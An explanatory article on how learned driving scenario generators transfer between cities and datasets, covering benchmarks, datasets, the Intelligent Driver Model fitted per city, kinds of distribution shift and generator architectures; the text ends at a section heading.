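# Zero-shot transfer of driving scenario generators across cities and datasets

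## Driving scenario generators and zero-shot transfer

A driving scenario generator is a computer model that produces the movements of road users, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians, on a given road map. Engineers use the generated traffic to test or train automated driving systems before the systems encounter similar situations on real streets. Learned generators learn movement patterns from recordings. A survey car drives through a city with cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), software or human labelers extract the path of every road user it passes, and the model is trained to match those paths.

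Suppose a developer has trained a generator on traffic in Boston and now wants to simulate traffic at a junction in Singapore. The developer loads the Singapore road map, with its lanes, crosswalks and signals, and the positions of every road user near the junction over the last few seconds. The generator returns a path for each of them. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, which sets the rules for the robotaxi company's competition for such models, requires 32 alternative eight-second futures generated from one second of history. Each future covers every car, pedestrian and cyclist in the scene, as well as the automated vehicle.

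Running the Boston model in Singapore with no training or tuning on Singapore data is *zero-shot transfer*. Boston is the *source* and Singapore the *target*. The model carries over its *interaction prior*, which is what it has learned about how road users respond to each other, such as how often they yield and how closely they follow. In Singapore, traffic keeps left, the junctions have different shapes, drivers may have different habits, and the data may have been recorded with different equipment. Researchers call any such difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on a *distribution shift*. Any of these shifts could make the generated traffic wrong, and the remedy depends on the cause. The main question about such transfers is how much of the measured loss in performance comes from local driving style, and how much from road layout, the side of the road and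 the recording method.

*A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines a scenario as x = {S, I, B}, where S is the static environment (road shape, signs, signals), I is the initial condition and properties of the moving objects, and B is their behavior over time. In the Sim Agents task, the developer supplies S and I, and the model generates B. In Waymo's wider *Scenario Generation* task, the model generates I as well. It receives the map, the past signal states, the automated vehicle's own track and the number of road users of each type, and it must place the road users, size them and move them through 91 time steps. When a model trained on Boston data is transferred to Singapore, the Singapore recording supplies local spacing and starting speeds in the narrower task, but in the wider task the model reproduces Boston's.

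### Why developers generate traffic

The obvious alternative to a learned generator is to replay the recording. This works until the vehicle under test does something the survey car did not, such as braking earlier, because a recorded driver cannot react to it. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, observe that replayed road users look far more aggressive than real ones, since they never leave their recorded route. Hand-written rules have the opposite problem. Montali and colleagues describe traffic as overly accommodating when it follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed largely from its distance to the car ahead. A learned generator is supposed to produce drivers who yield as much as real ones do, which may well vary by city.

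Rarity is the other reason. Collisions are so infrequent that ordinary recordings hold few dangerous scenes, so Ding and colleagues treat the making of such scenes as an optimization problem:

θ̂ = arg max E[ g(F(x)) ], with x drawn from p_θ

Here p_θ is the generator's distribution over scenarios, F is the driving system under test, and g measures risk, for instance by the collision rate. Solving the problem means shifting the generator toward scenes that are risky for the tested system. One common method is to pick an *adversarial agent*, a simulated road user whose behavior the method alters to endanger the tested vehicle. Another is *guidance*, which steers a generative model at sampling time with the gradient of an added objective, such as causing a conflict. Ding and colleagues add that the scene must also be one that could really happen. In a learned generator, much of this plausibility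 comes from the prior, so a prior learned in a different city can allow crashes that no local driver would cause or rule out crashes that local drivers do cause.

### Generators, predictors and driving policies

Much of the evidence on transfer comes from two related kinds of model, because researchers have tested them in new cities more often than scenario generators. A *trajectory predictor* forecasts where the road users around a vehicle will go in the next few seconds. A *driving policy* chooses the movements of only the automated vehicle. The simplest way to train a policy is *behavior cloning*, in which the policy learns to copy recorded human actions.

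Motion predictors, driving policies and scenario generators all learn from the same kind of driving log, often the same files. Waymo's generator competition uses the training, validation and test data of its prediction competition, and Montali and colleagues found that every 2023 entry built mainly on existing prediction methods. Any of these models can therefore learn local driving habits from the logs. They differ in what counts as success. A predictor should cover the likely futures accurately, a policy should make progress safely and comfortably, and a generator should reproduce the whole distribution of human behavior, including bad driving.

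They also differ in how researchers test them. In an *open-loop test*, researchers compare predicted movement with recorded movement, and the predictions never alter the scene. In a *closed-loop rollout*, each predicted step becomes the input for the next. The Sim Agents rules require a closed-loop rollout of 80 steps, each of which moves everyone in the scene forward by a tenth of a second. They also require separate components for the automated vehicle's step and everyone else's, each using only the shared past, so that a developer could swap in a new release of the driving software and keep the traffic model.

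Open-loop and closed-loop scores are poor predictors of each other. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, scored several driving policies from 0 to 1 in both kinds of test. UrbanDriver, trained by imitation, scored 0.90 in open loop and 0.67 in closed loop with traffic that reacts to it. A planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model scored 0.30 and 0.76. The reacting traffic followed a rule similar to the planner's, which gave the planner some advantage, but it also scored higher than UrbanDriver in closed loop with replayed traffic (0.73 against 0.68). A small error stays small in open loop, but in closed loop it puts the vehicle in a position slightly unlike any in the training data, where the next error tends to be larger.

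If a predictor trained in Boston loses accuracy in Singapore, that is good evidence that the movement patterns it learned fit Singapore badly. It is weak evidence about how a generator's traffic would behave there after eight seconds of using its own earlier output as input. Evidence from driving policies includes this feedback, but only for one vehicle with a goal to reach.

### The datasets

The transfer experiments repeatedly use four public datasets. For *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) picked 1,000 interesting scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving in Boston and Singapore; Boston supplies 55% of the labeled frames. Karnchanachari and colleagues built nuPlan, a much larger dataset for testing driving policies, in those two cities plus Pittsburgh and Las Vegas. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced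 the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which covers six US cities. *Argoverse 2* also covers six US cities, and Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), who introduced it, warn that pedestrian behavior learned in one city might not generalize to another.

| Dataset | Places | Size | History given to the model | Clip length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 5.5 hours | 2 s | 20 s |
| nuPlan | Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas, Singapore | 1,282 hours | up to 2 s | simulations of up to 15 s |
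| Waymo Open Motion | six US cities | 574 hours | 1 s | 9.1 s, cut from 20 s segments |
| Argoverse 2 | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington DC | 763 hours | 5 s | 11 s |

The nuPlan history and simulation lengths are those used in nuPlan's (2023) planning competition. Singapore is the only place in the table where traffic keeps left, so any experiment on these data that changes the driving side also changes the city and anything else particular to Singapore.

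The datasets also differ in how their makers chose and labeled the scenes. Ettinger and colleagues searched a far larger archive for merges, unprotected turns, close passes and similar encounters, and Wilson and colleagues also looked for crowded or unusual scenes. The nuPlan team left out night and heavy rain, which would have hurt its automatic labeling, while about 12% of the labeled frames in nuScenes are from night and 19% from rain. Human annotators labeled nuScenes at two frames per second, whereas the Waymo and Argoverse 2 tracks have ten. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) report in *nuScenes Revisited* that the nuScenes team discarded any labeled box with no lidar or radar points, so some hidden or distant road users are missing from the labels.

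### Measuring generated traffic

The oldest measures are distances. Displacement error is the distance in meters between a generated path and the recorded one. *ADE* averages it over time and *FDE* takes it at the last step:

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖sₜ − ŝₜ‖  and  FDE = ‖s_T − ŝ_T‖

where sₜ is the generated position at step t, ŝₜ the recorded one and T the number of steps. If a generated car is 1, 2 and 6 meters off at three successive steps, its ADE is 3 meters and its FDE 6. Since a driver at a junction might reasonably turn or go straight, researchers often let the model offer several paths and count only the closest, which gives minADE and minFDE.

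Other measures do not require a matching path. The *collision rate* is the share of generated road users whose outlines overlap another's, and the *off-road rate* is the share that leave the drivable area. Both are easy to interpret, though traffic that stands still has a collision rate of zero.

The *Sim Agents realism score* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely simulated motion, interaction and map use match recorded traffic. For each road user the evaluator takes the 32 generated futures, builds a histogram of some quantity, say speed, and looks up how probable that histogram makes the recorded value. It averages the logarithms of these probabilities over time and converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. A weighted mean over all the quantities and all the scenes gives the score. Since 2025 there have been ten quantities:

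- Motion: linear speed, linear acceleration, angular speed (how fast the heading changes) and angular acceleration.
- Interaction: whether the road user collides, its distance to the nearest object, and the time to collision if speeds stay constant, which counts for vehicles only.
- Map use: whether it leaves the road, its distance to the road edge, and whether a vehicle runs a red light.

The 2023 version had nine measures, without the red-light measure, and gave collisions and road departures double weight. For that version, Montali and colleagues chose speed over velocity partly because directions of travel can be specific to a city, depending on which way its streets run.

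In the 2023 results, a model that emits random paths scored 0.155, one that keeps every road user at its last speed and heading scored 0.287, and the best entry scored 0.645. Copying the recorded future scored only 0.722, because the formula does not require events to happen at their exact recorded times. Montali and colleagues treat that figure as the practical ceiling, so the useful range of scores is narrow. Waymo keeps separate leaderboards for earlier versions of the formula, so scores from different years are not directly comparable. Liang's *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, a traffic simulator that has no learned behavior and runs on explicit driving models with fewer than 100 tunable parameters.

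The 2023 results again show how badly a predictor can do as a generator. Montali and colleagues ran Wayformer, a predictor trained in open loop, as simulated traffic. It scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second. Without any change of city, its score fell to 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second, as the rules require. That is not far above the constant-speed baseline.

### Layout, behavior and recording shift

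*Layout shift* is a change in road layout, driving side, speeds or traffic density between source and target. For example, left turns cross oncoming traffic in Boston, while right turns do in Singapore. A generator trained on Boston data therefore has many examples of drivers waiting for a gap before turning left, but few or none of drivers doing so before turning right.

*Behavior shift* is a change in what drivers do in the same situation. Karnchanachari and colleagues mention Pittsburgh's custom precedence patterns for left turns. An oncoming driver there may let the first left-turning car go as the light turns green. A generator trained in a city without that custom would keep the turning car waiting, even at an identical junction with identical traffic, and nothing in the road map would correct it.

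*Recording shift* is a change in sensors, labeling, map format or scene selection between datasets. If a driver brakes sharply for half a second, a dataset with ten labels per second records about five positions from the maneuver, while one with two labels per second records one, so the braking looks gentler or vanishes. Selecting scenes for close passes also makes a dataset's cities look more aggressive than they are. To convert several datasets to a common format for *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) had to equalize history lengths and the spacing of map points, which is about 1 meter in nuScenes and 0.5 meters in the Waymo data. They caution that differences in annotation noise may survive the conversion.

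Comparing cities within one dataset is cleaner than comparing datasets because fewer things change at once. Caesar and colleagues used cars with an identical sensor layout in Boston and Singapore, so moving between these cities within nuScenes changes the road layout and perhaps the behavior, while the recording method stays nearly fixed. Moving from nuScenes to the Waymo data can change all three.

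Two numbers summarize a transfer. The *transfer gap* is the difference in error on target data between the transferred model and the same model trained on the target. The *error ratio* is a model's error on the target divided by its error on its own source. Both can be calculated from the results of Feng and colleagues, who trained a predictor called AutoBot separately on 10,000 nuPlan samples from each city. The Boston-trained version had an error of 2.2 in Boston and 3.4 in Singapore, and the Singapore-trained version had an error of 2.1 in Singapore.

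transfer gap = 3.4 − 2.1 = 1.3

error ratio = 3.4 / 2.2 ≈ 1.5

The error here is minFDE plus a penalty between 0 and 1 for giving the best path a low probability, so at least 0.3 meters of the 1.3 gap must come from distance. The ratio is easier to compute because it needs no model trained in Singapore, but it also rises when the target city is harder for every model to predict. The gap removes that difficulty but requires local training data. The two measures agree in this example because AutoBot's error is about the same in each city when it is trained there. Since both cities come from nuPlan, recording shift should account for little of the gap. The rest comes from a mixture of left-hand traffic, different streets and different drivers, and neither measure shows how much each contributes.

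## How driving differs from city to city

Driving style can explain a transfer gap only if drivers in the two places behave differently in the same situation. To check whether they do, some researchers fit one simple driver model to recordings from each place and compare the parameters, while others measure following distances and yielding directly. The two methods sometimes give conflicting results even on which country's drivers follow more closely.

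### The Intelligent Driver Model

The simple model is usually the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the car-following formula that also moves the reacting traffic in nuPlan. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed v, the bumper-to-bumper gap s to the car ahead, and the closing speed Δv, which is the car's own speed minus the leader's:

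acceleration = a [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)² ]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The part with v₀ makes the car speed up until it reaches its target speed. The part with s* makes it brake when the actual gap s is small compared with the desired gap s*. The exponent δ controls how the acceleration fades near the target speed, and Treiber and colleagues set it to 4. That leaves five parameters to describe a driver:

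- Target speed (v₀): the speed the driver would hold on an empty road.
- Minimum gap (s₀): the distance the driver leaves when traffic is standing still.
- Headway time (T): the extra distance the driver leaves per unit of speed. A headway of 1.5 seconds adds 1.5 meters for every meter per second.
- Maximum acceleration (a): how hard the driver pulls away from a standstill with nothing ahead.
- Maximum deceleration (b): how hard the driver is content to brake when approaching a slower car.

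The last parameter, b, has a misleading name. Treiber and colleagues call it the comfortable deceleration, but the model brakes harder than b in an emergency. Since b appears under the square root in the denominator, a low value increases the desired gap whenever the car is closing on its leader, and the driver starts braking early.

When both cars travel at the same speed, Δv is zero and the desired gap is s₀ + vT. The car settles at a slightly larger gap (about 3% larger at half the target speed), but the difference is small enough to ignore here.

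The model does not include lane changes, and each car reacts only to the car directly ahead. It therefore cannot represent Pittsburgh's custom of letting a driver turn left before oncoming traffic proceeds.

### Parameters for four cities

Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving*, fitted the IDM to the nuPlan recordings from each city. They used a grid search, which tries every combination of a set of candidate values. For each combination θ they simulated the traffic in the recordings while the survey car repeated its recorded path. They kept the combination whose simulated positions came closest to the recorded ones:

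θ* = arg min ‖X_sim(θ) − X_log‖²

Here X_sim(θ) holds the simulated positions of all the road users and X_log the recorded ones. The search over all training recordings from each city gave these values:

| City | Target speed (m/s) | Minimum gap (m) | Headway time (s) | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | Maximum deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 10 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
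| Boston | 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Singapore | 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Las Vegas | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Default | 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Vasudevan and colleagues describe Boston drivers as more aggressive than Pittsburgh drivers because they keep a smaller minimum gap, and the table agrees, with 1 meter against 2. But the minimum gap is only part of the distance that a moving car keeps. Consider a car traveling at 5 m/s (18 km/h), first behind a leader at the same speed and then approaching a stationary one. The formula gives these desired gaps:

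| City | Leader also at 5 m/s | Leader stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 3.5 m | 17.9 m |
| Pittsburgh | 4.5 m | 10.4 m |
| Boston | 8.5 m | 13.2 m |
| Singapore | 10.0 m | 18.8 m |

Which city's drivers seem most aggressive depends on the parameter and the speed being compared. In steady traffic at 5 m/s, the Boston model leaves almost twice as much room as the Pittsburgh model. The two leave equal gaps at 1 m/s, and the Boston model follows more closely only below that speed, when traffic has almost stopped. The Las Vegas model varies even more. It follows most closely in steady traffic, but its desired gap is nearly the largest when the car ahead is stationary, because its deceleration parameter is so low. Vasudevan and colleagues group Las Vegas with Boston as the cities that tailgate, but rank Las Vegas as the least aggressive of the four by acceleration and deceleration.

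They also plot the recorded distance between the survey car and the car ahead, which is also lower on average in Boston than in Pittsburgh. Karnchanachari and colleagues report that nuPlan's own operators drove the survey cars by hand, on routes they knew, with instructions to drive naturally and safely. The plot therefore shows how trained operators drove in Boston traffic, which may differ from how Bostonians drive. Slow, dense traffic also shortens the average gap, regardless of drivers' habits.

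The fitted parameters describe the other road users, but they also reflect much besides driving style. Double parking is common in the Boston recordings, and Vasudevan and colleagues note that the IDM can treat a parked car as a leader and stop behind it. A search that minimizes position error may adjust the parameters to compensate for such stops. The grid also seems coarse, since every value in the table is a multiple of 0.5. Half a second of headway is 2.5 meters at 5 m/s, more than the whole difference between Pittsburgh and Las Vegas. The target speed is 10 m/s in all four cities, although some Las Vegas intersections have eight parallel lanes in each direction, and people probably drive faster there than on a Boston side street.

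A fitted parameter can differ widely from the behavior it is named after. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Car-Following Behavior on Urban Expressways in Shanghai*, fitted the IDM to each of 42 drivers and also measured the same quantities directly. The fitted headway averaged 0.88 seconds and the measured headway 1.80 seconds, with a correlation of only 0.44 across drivers. For comfortable deceleration, there was practically no correlation (−0.07). The fitted values still reproduced the drivers' spacing better than the measured values did. The parameters compensate for each other and for whatever the formula leaves out, so individual parameters may not match the driver's behavior even when the model fits well.

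This may not matter much for a simulation, since the Boston parameters as a set still best reproduce Boston traffic with this formula. It matters when someone treats a single parameter from the set as a measure of local driving style.

### Variation within a city

Drivers in the same city also differ a good deal from each other. Zhu and colleagues studied 42 people driving on the same kind of road in Shanghai. They fitted the IDM to some of each driver's trips and tested it on that driver's other trips, which gave an average spacing error of 19%. When they used one driver's parameters to predict another driver, the error rose to 31%, and five simulated cars crashed.

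Vasudevan and colleagues found something similar in nuPlan. They repeated their search for each recording, which gave one set of parameters per scene, and then grouped scenes with similar parameters into clusters, regardless of city. Their planner performed best on the training data with 16 clusters, four times the number of cities, so they used that number. One cluster contains drivers who follow the car ahead closely, and another contains drivers who leave a larger gap. Many of the behaviors occur in more than one city.

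A neural network called BehaviorNet uses these clusters to predict which IDM parameters fit a scene. Its inputs are the last two seconds of movement of nearby road users and the lanes within 100 meters of the automated vehicle. One version predicts the parameters of a city, and the other picks one of the 16 clusters.

A planner called AdaptiveDriver then proposes many paths for the automated vehicle, with different speeds and positions in the lane. It simulates how the surrounding cars would respond to each path if they drove with the predicted parameters. It scores the results for safety, progress and comfort, and follows the path that scores best. Its predecessor, PDM-C, works the same way but assumes every other car keeps a constant speed.

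On nuPlan's harder test, with reacting traffic, PDM-C scored 75.18 out of 100, AdaptiveDriver with city parameters 78.02, and AdaptiveDriver with clusters 78.87. On the standard validation scenes, they scored 91.79, 93.28 and 93.49. Clusters beat cities by less than a point on both tests. The gain from PDM-C to the city version was larger, but it combines two changes, because the city version makes the imagined traffic react and also gives it local parameters. On 560 scenes, Vasudevan and colleagues skipped the prediction and gave the planner the best-fitting parameters directly. It scored 95.20 with the best parameters for the city and 95.47 with the best for each scene, so even perfect knowledge of a scene's style added only 0.27 points.

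They also trained the cluster version on three cities and tested it on the fourth, again with the 560 scenes:

| Test city | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four | Loss, reacting traffic | Loss, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 97.21 | 97.25 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Singapore | 95.12 | 95.20 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Boston | 96.23 | 96.44 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Pittsburgh | 92.02 | 92.42 | 0.40 | 0.79 |

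The two middle columns give scores in reactive traffic. Elsewhere, the paper gives the Singapore score after training on all four cities as 95.30, which would make the Singapore loss 0.18. All the losses are much smaller than the difference between cities. Even when trained on all four, the planner scores almost five points lower in Pittsburgh than in Las Vegas. Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that AdaptiveDriver generalizes to new cities, and the scores support that conclusion for this planner.

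These results are weaker evidence that local style matters little, because nuPlan's reacting cars all run on the IDM with one fixed set of parameters. In the reacting test, simulated drivers in Boston and Singapore follow the same rule, and local habits remain mainly in the cars' starting positions and speeds and in the replayed pedestrians and cyclists. Replayed traffic keeps the real local driving, although it cannot respond to the planner. With replayed traffic, the Pittsburgh loss roughly doubles but is still under one point.

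AdaptiveDriver also learns very little that could go wrong in a new place. The network only selects five numbers, while the lanes come from the map and the movement comes from a formula. This is probably why its performance drops so little in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. A model that has learned whole paths from right-hand traffic lacks that protection. The experiment suggests that two seconds of local movement can provide much of the information a model needs about how closely drivers follow each other, even in a city absent from its training data.

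### Following distance across countries

Fitted parameters cause the same difficulty in comparisons between countries. In *Differences in Freeway Car Following*, Wang, Zhu and Wang measured a median time gap on freeways of 1.73 seconds in Shanghai and 1.53 seconds in Ann Arbor, Michigan, so the Americans followed slightly more closely. Yet *Calibrating Car-Following Models on Urban Expressways for Chinese Drivers* reports a fitted IDM headway for Shanghai drivers that is only a third of that of American drivers in an earlier study, which, taken alone, would suggest that Shanghai drivers follow extremely closely.

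Part of the disagreement must come from the method, because Zhu and colleagues' fitted headways fell far below the measured ones. The American drivers and the roads also differed. The answer depends on speed too. Wang and colleagues found that Shanghai drivers kept shorter time gaps than Ann Arbor drivers below 60 km/h but longer ones above 100 km/h. A generator trained in Ann Arbor could therefore leave too much room in slow Shanghai traffic and too little in fast traffic, and no single adjustment for "aggressive Chinese drivers" would correct both errors.

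Differences in traffic conditions can also be mistaken for differences in driving culture. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define driving culture as an informal, collective pattern of behavior that goes beyond traffic rules. They compare highway recordings from Germany, China and the United States. Most of the German cars travel at 15 to 45 m/s, while the Chinese and American cars mostly stay below 25 m/s. The slowest third of the Chinese drivers average 2.3 m/s (about 8 km/h), which on a highway means a traffic jam. The study excludes traffic rules, signs and road infrastructure, so its comparison cannot show whether drivers in a country are slower because they are cautious or because the road is congested.

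The Chinese and American recordings are closer in speed, but average accelerations in the American data are roughly four to five times those in the Chinese data (1.1 against 0.20 m/s² for the slowest third of drivers, and 1.4 against 0.39 for the fastest). Driving style is unlikely to explain so large a difference, and the recording method may contribute to it. The American recordings come from NGSIM, an older dataset filmed from tall structures beside the road. *FollowNet* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) used a reconstructed version of part of NGSIM because the original contains measurement errors. Small errors in position become large errors in acceleration, because acceleration is calculated from changes in position over very short intervals.

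Chen and colleagues removed one source of difference between five public datasets by applying the same rules to all of them. They kept only events in which a car follows the same leader for at least 15 seconds, which left more than 80,000. The largest average gaps were in the Lyft dataset and the smallest in Waymo's, although both were recorded in the United States. Chen and colleagues attribute the small Waymo gaps to congested city streets. Both datasets also include automated vehicles among the leaders and followers, so a model trained on them partly learns how people drive near automated vehicles, or how those vehicles drive.

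Driving may still differ between countries. *cross cultural analysis of car following dynamics* (2025) compares ten open datasets from several countries and reports that most of the distributions overlap substantially, while time headway and time to collision differ significantly. These two quantities matter most for a safety test, so a generator could match local traffic in most respects and still misrepresent how close vehicles come to crashing. But the datasets also mix highways with city streets, which may explain some of the difference. *Comparison of Car-Following Behavior in Terms of Safety Indicators* (2020), a study of China and Sweden, notes that direct comparisons on real roads are rare.

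### Rules, roads and habits

Driving differs from city to city in at least four ways: formal rules, the side of the road, road design, and informal habits, including whether people obey the rules. A detailed map can supply the first three. The maps in the INTERACTION dataset, for instance, store right of way and speed limits along with the lanes. Maps don't contain habits, so a generator can learn them only from recorded movement.

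Behavior at pedestrian crossings can differ greatly from what the law requires. Chinese law requires drivers to stop for a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, but few do so voluntarily, according to *Analysis of Pedestrian Street-Crossing Decision-Making Based on Vehicle Deceleration-Safety Gap*. A review of external displays for automated vehicles, *eHMI*, describes German drivers as very willing to yield where pedestrians have priority, and Chinese pedestrians as preferring to wait until the car has stopped because they do not trust it to stop. Drivers' and pedestrians' habits reinforce each other, so a generator that combined German drivers with Chinese pedestrians would produce scenes in which both wait. Yielding also varies with the situation. *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China* cites earlier findings that drivers yield less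 often to small groups, and that some accelerate to discourage pedestrians from crossing.

The formal rule at roundabouts, that entering cars yield to circulating ones, is almost the same in Britain, the United States and India, but drivers follow it to different degrees. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models reason about regional driving, describes it as a strong norm in Britain and as less consistently followed in the United States. In India, compliance is so weak that the authorities have put traffic signals on many large roundabouts. These are short descriptions written for a test, without measurements behind them, but the Indian example shows that habit and road design are hard to separate, because drivers' habits can lead authorities to change the roads.

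Engineers usually measure this behavior by the critical gap, the shortest gap in circulating traffic that a typical entering driver will accept. The critical gap depends on the roundabout's geometry as well as drivers' temperament, and tends to be longer where neighboring entries are farther apart, so a fair comparison between countries requires similar roundabouts.

*INTERACTION Dataset* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presents drone recordings of traffic in the United States, China, Germany and Bulgaria, all of which drive on the right. The recordings include three roundabouts, one each in the United States, Germany and China, where entering cars yield and there are no stop signs. They also include two merges, one in Germany and one in China, where cars from two lanes take turns. Because the traffic rules are nearly the same and the drones and processing methods differ little, differences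 in driving between these sites should mostly come from road design, traffic and habit.

It is still hard to separate driving habits from the effects of traffic and location. The American roundabout carried about 24 vehicles per minute during filming, the German one 20 and the Chinese one 9. Drivers in lighter traffic have less reason to force their way in, whatever the local custom. The German merge is on a city street and the Chinese one at a highway entrance. Zhan and colleagues write that driving cultures in these countries differ remarkably, but with only one matched roundabout per country, a German habit can't be distinguished from a habit of drivers at that roundabout. They also chose busy places and rush hours to film as many close encounters as possible. One of the clearest violations in their paper comes from an American roundabout, where an entering driver forces a circulating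 car to stop.

The same kind of selection complicates comparisons between the larger datasets. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *InterHub*, searched four of them for interactions and calculated the intensity of each, defined as the smallest total acceleration and braking that would keep the vehicles from meeting at the same point. The average was 2.02 m/s² in the Waymo data and 1.30 in nuPlan. Waymo's scenes come from a deliberate search for such encounters, so the higher average doesn't show that drivers in its cities leave smaller margins. Jiang and colleagues also measured the time between one vehicle leaving the point of conflict and the next arriving. The average minimum was nearly the same in both datasets, at 0.84 seconds in the Waymo data and 0.85 in nuPlan.

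## How a learned driving prior fails on unfamiliar data

A transferred generator can produce wrong traffic for several reasons, and it helps to split the probability of a scenario into three factors:

p(scenario) = p(map) · p(initial scene | map) · p(paths | initial scene, map)

Here p(map) describes which road layouts occur, p(initial scene | map) describes where road users start and how fast they are moving, and p(paths | initial scene, map) describes what they do next. These are probability distributions over the S, I and B in Ding and colleagues' definition.

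Some generators learn all three. In *Scenario Dreamer*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2025) train one model to create lanes and road users together and a second to move the road users. *SceneStreamer* (2025) takes the map as given and generates everything else, including the initial road users and the traffic signals. The Sim Agents task requires only the path distribution.

Each kind of shift changes different factors:

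| | Layout shift | Behavior shift | Recording shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | junction shapes, driving side, speed limits | no change | lane format, spacing of map points |
| Initial scene, given the map | traffic density, starting speeds | starting gaps between cars | which road users have labels, which scenes the makers selected |
| Paths, given both | no change in the true distribution, but unfamiliar inputs for the model | yielding, following, merging | apparent speed and braking |

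Layout shift can make a model generate wrong paths even if drivers behave the same everywhere. Suppose Singapore drivers would do exactly what Boston drivers do in any given scene. The correct path distribution for each scene is then the same in both cities, but a model trained on Boston data has learned it only for the kinds of scene that occur in Boston. Under behavior shift, the correct distribution for a given scene changes between cities.

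Some of what looks like driving style in a transfer experiment may result from gaps in the map. For example, if a dataset's maps omit yield signs, its drivers appear to slow down for no reason, and a model cannot distinguish that from a local habit.

Errors in the initial scene are comparatively easy to fix. Rowe and colleagues' generator draws the number of road users and lanes from statistics of its training set, so by default it would reproduce the source's traffic density in a new city. A user can instead set the numbers directly. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) draws the number of vehicles per kilometer from a distribution specific to the target city, which traffic sensors or aerial images can supply. Neither the sensors nor the images record how drivers respond to each other, which the path distribution has to describe.

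### Where a model stores driving habits

Three families of model are common, and each stores the path distribution in its own way.

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) gives each road user a short vector of random numbers, z, which stands for whatever the scene leaves open, such as whether a driver will yield. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, use one network to turn the past movements X and the map M into a probability distribution over these vectors, and another, the decoder d, to turn sampled vectors into paths Y:

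Z ~ p(Z | X, M),  Y = d(Z, X, M)

Z is the set of all vectors in the scene. During training, a third network also receives the recorded future and estimates which vectors would have produced it. The training loss penalizes the distance between decoded and recorded paths, the mismatch between the two distributions over Z, and collisions. *TrafficSim* (2021) describes such vectors as capturing each driver's goals and style as well as interactions. If 80% of the recorded drivers yield at a certain kind of crossing, the model should assign about 80% of the probability to vectors that decode to yielding.

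A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation*, take the recorded control sequence u (the driving commands that produce the paths) for all road users and mix it with random noise ε:

ũₖ = √ᾱₖ · u + √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε

ᾱₖ falls toward zero as the step k increases, so ũₖ is almost pure noise at the last step. A network learns to estimate u from ũₖ, k and the scene. To generate traffic, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. The yielding rate is implicit in the denoising network, so 80% of the random starting points should end as yielding. Guidance also pushes the sample toward a collision at these same steps.

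A *next-token model* treats driving like text. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SMART*, cut recorded paths into half-second movements, collect typical ones into a vocabulary, and train a network to assign a probability to each possible next movement:

p(paths | initial scene, map) = ∏ₜ ∏ᵢ p(aᵢ at step t+1 | all movements up to t, map)

Here aᵢ is the movement of road user i. Training raises the probability of the movement the driver actually made. The yielding rate is easiest to see in this family, where it is the probability the model assigns to braking when a car approaches someone who wants to cross.

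None of these models stores the yielding rate separately, where an engineer could look it up and replace it. The same network weights determine how a car goes around a corner and whether it lets another car in. By contrast, AdaptiveDriver describes the local style with five numbers and uses a formula to compute driving behavior from them.

### Situations outside the training range

Suppose a generator trained only on Boston data must simulate a Singapore driver turning right across oncoming traffic. The network still returns a distribution over paths, because these models cannot abstain. The closest patterns in its training data are probably Boston's right turns, which don't cross oncoming traffic, so the simulated car may turn without waiting for a gap.

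The resulting path can look normal. Rempe and colleagues' decoder predicts only accelerations, which then pass through the *bicycle model*, a simple set of equations for how a steered vehicle moves. This keeps the motion physically plausible even when the vector z is unlikely. In Wu and colleagues' model, every half-second movement comes from a recording. Both designs build smoothness into the output, so a smooth path is not evidence that the training data included a similar situation.

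A similar failure can occur within a single city. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) describes a junction where most recorded drivers go straight. A policy trained to imitate them performs well when its goal is also straight ahead, but can produce unreasonable paths when its goal is in another direction.

This kind of failure is often the easiest to detect, because a car that turns into oncoming traffic tends to raise the collision rate, and one that takes the wrong path through an unfamiliar junction may leave the road.

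### The wrong local response

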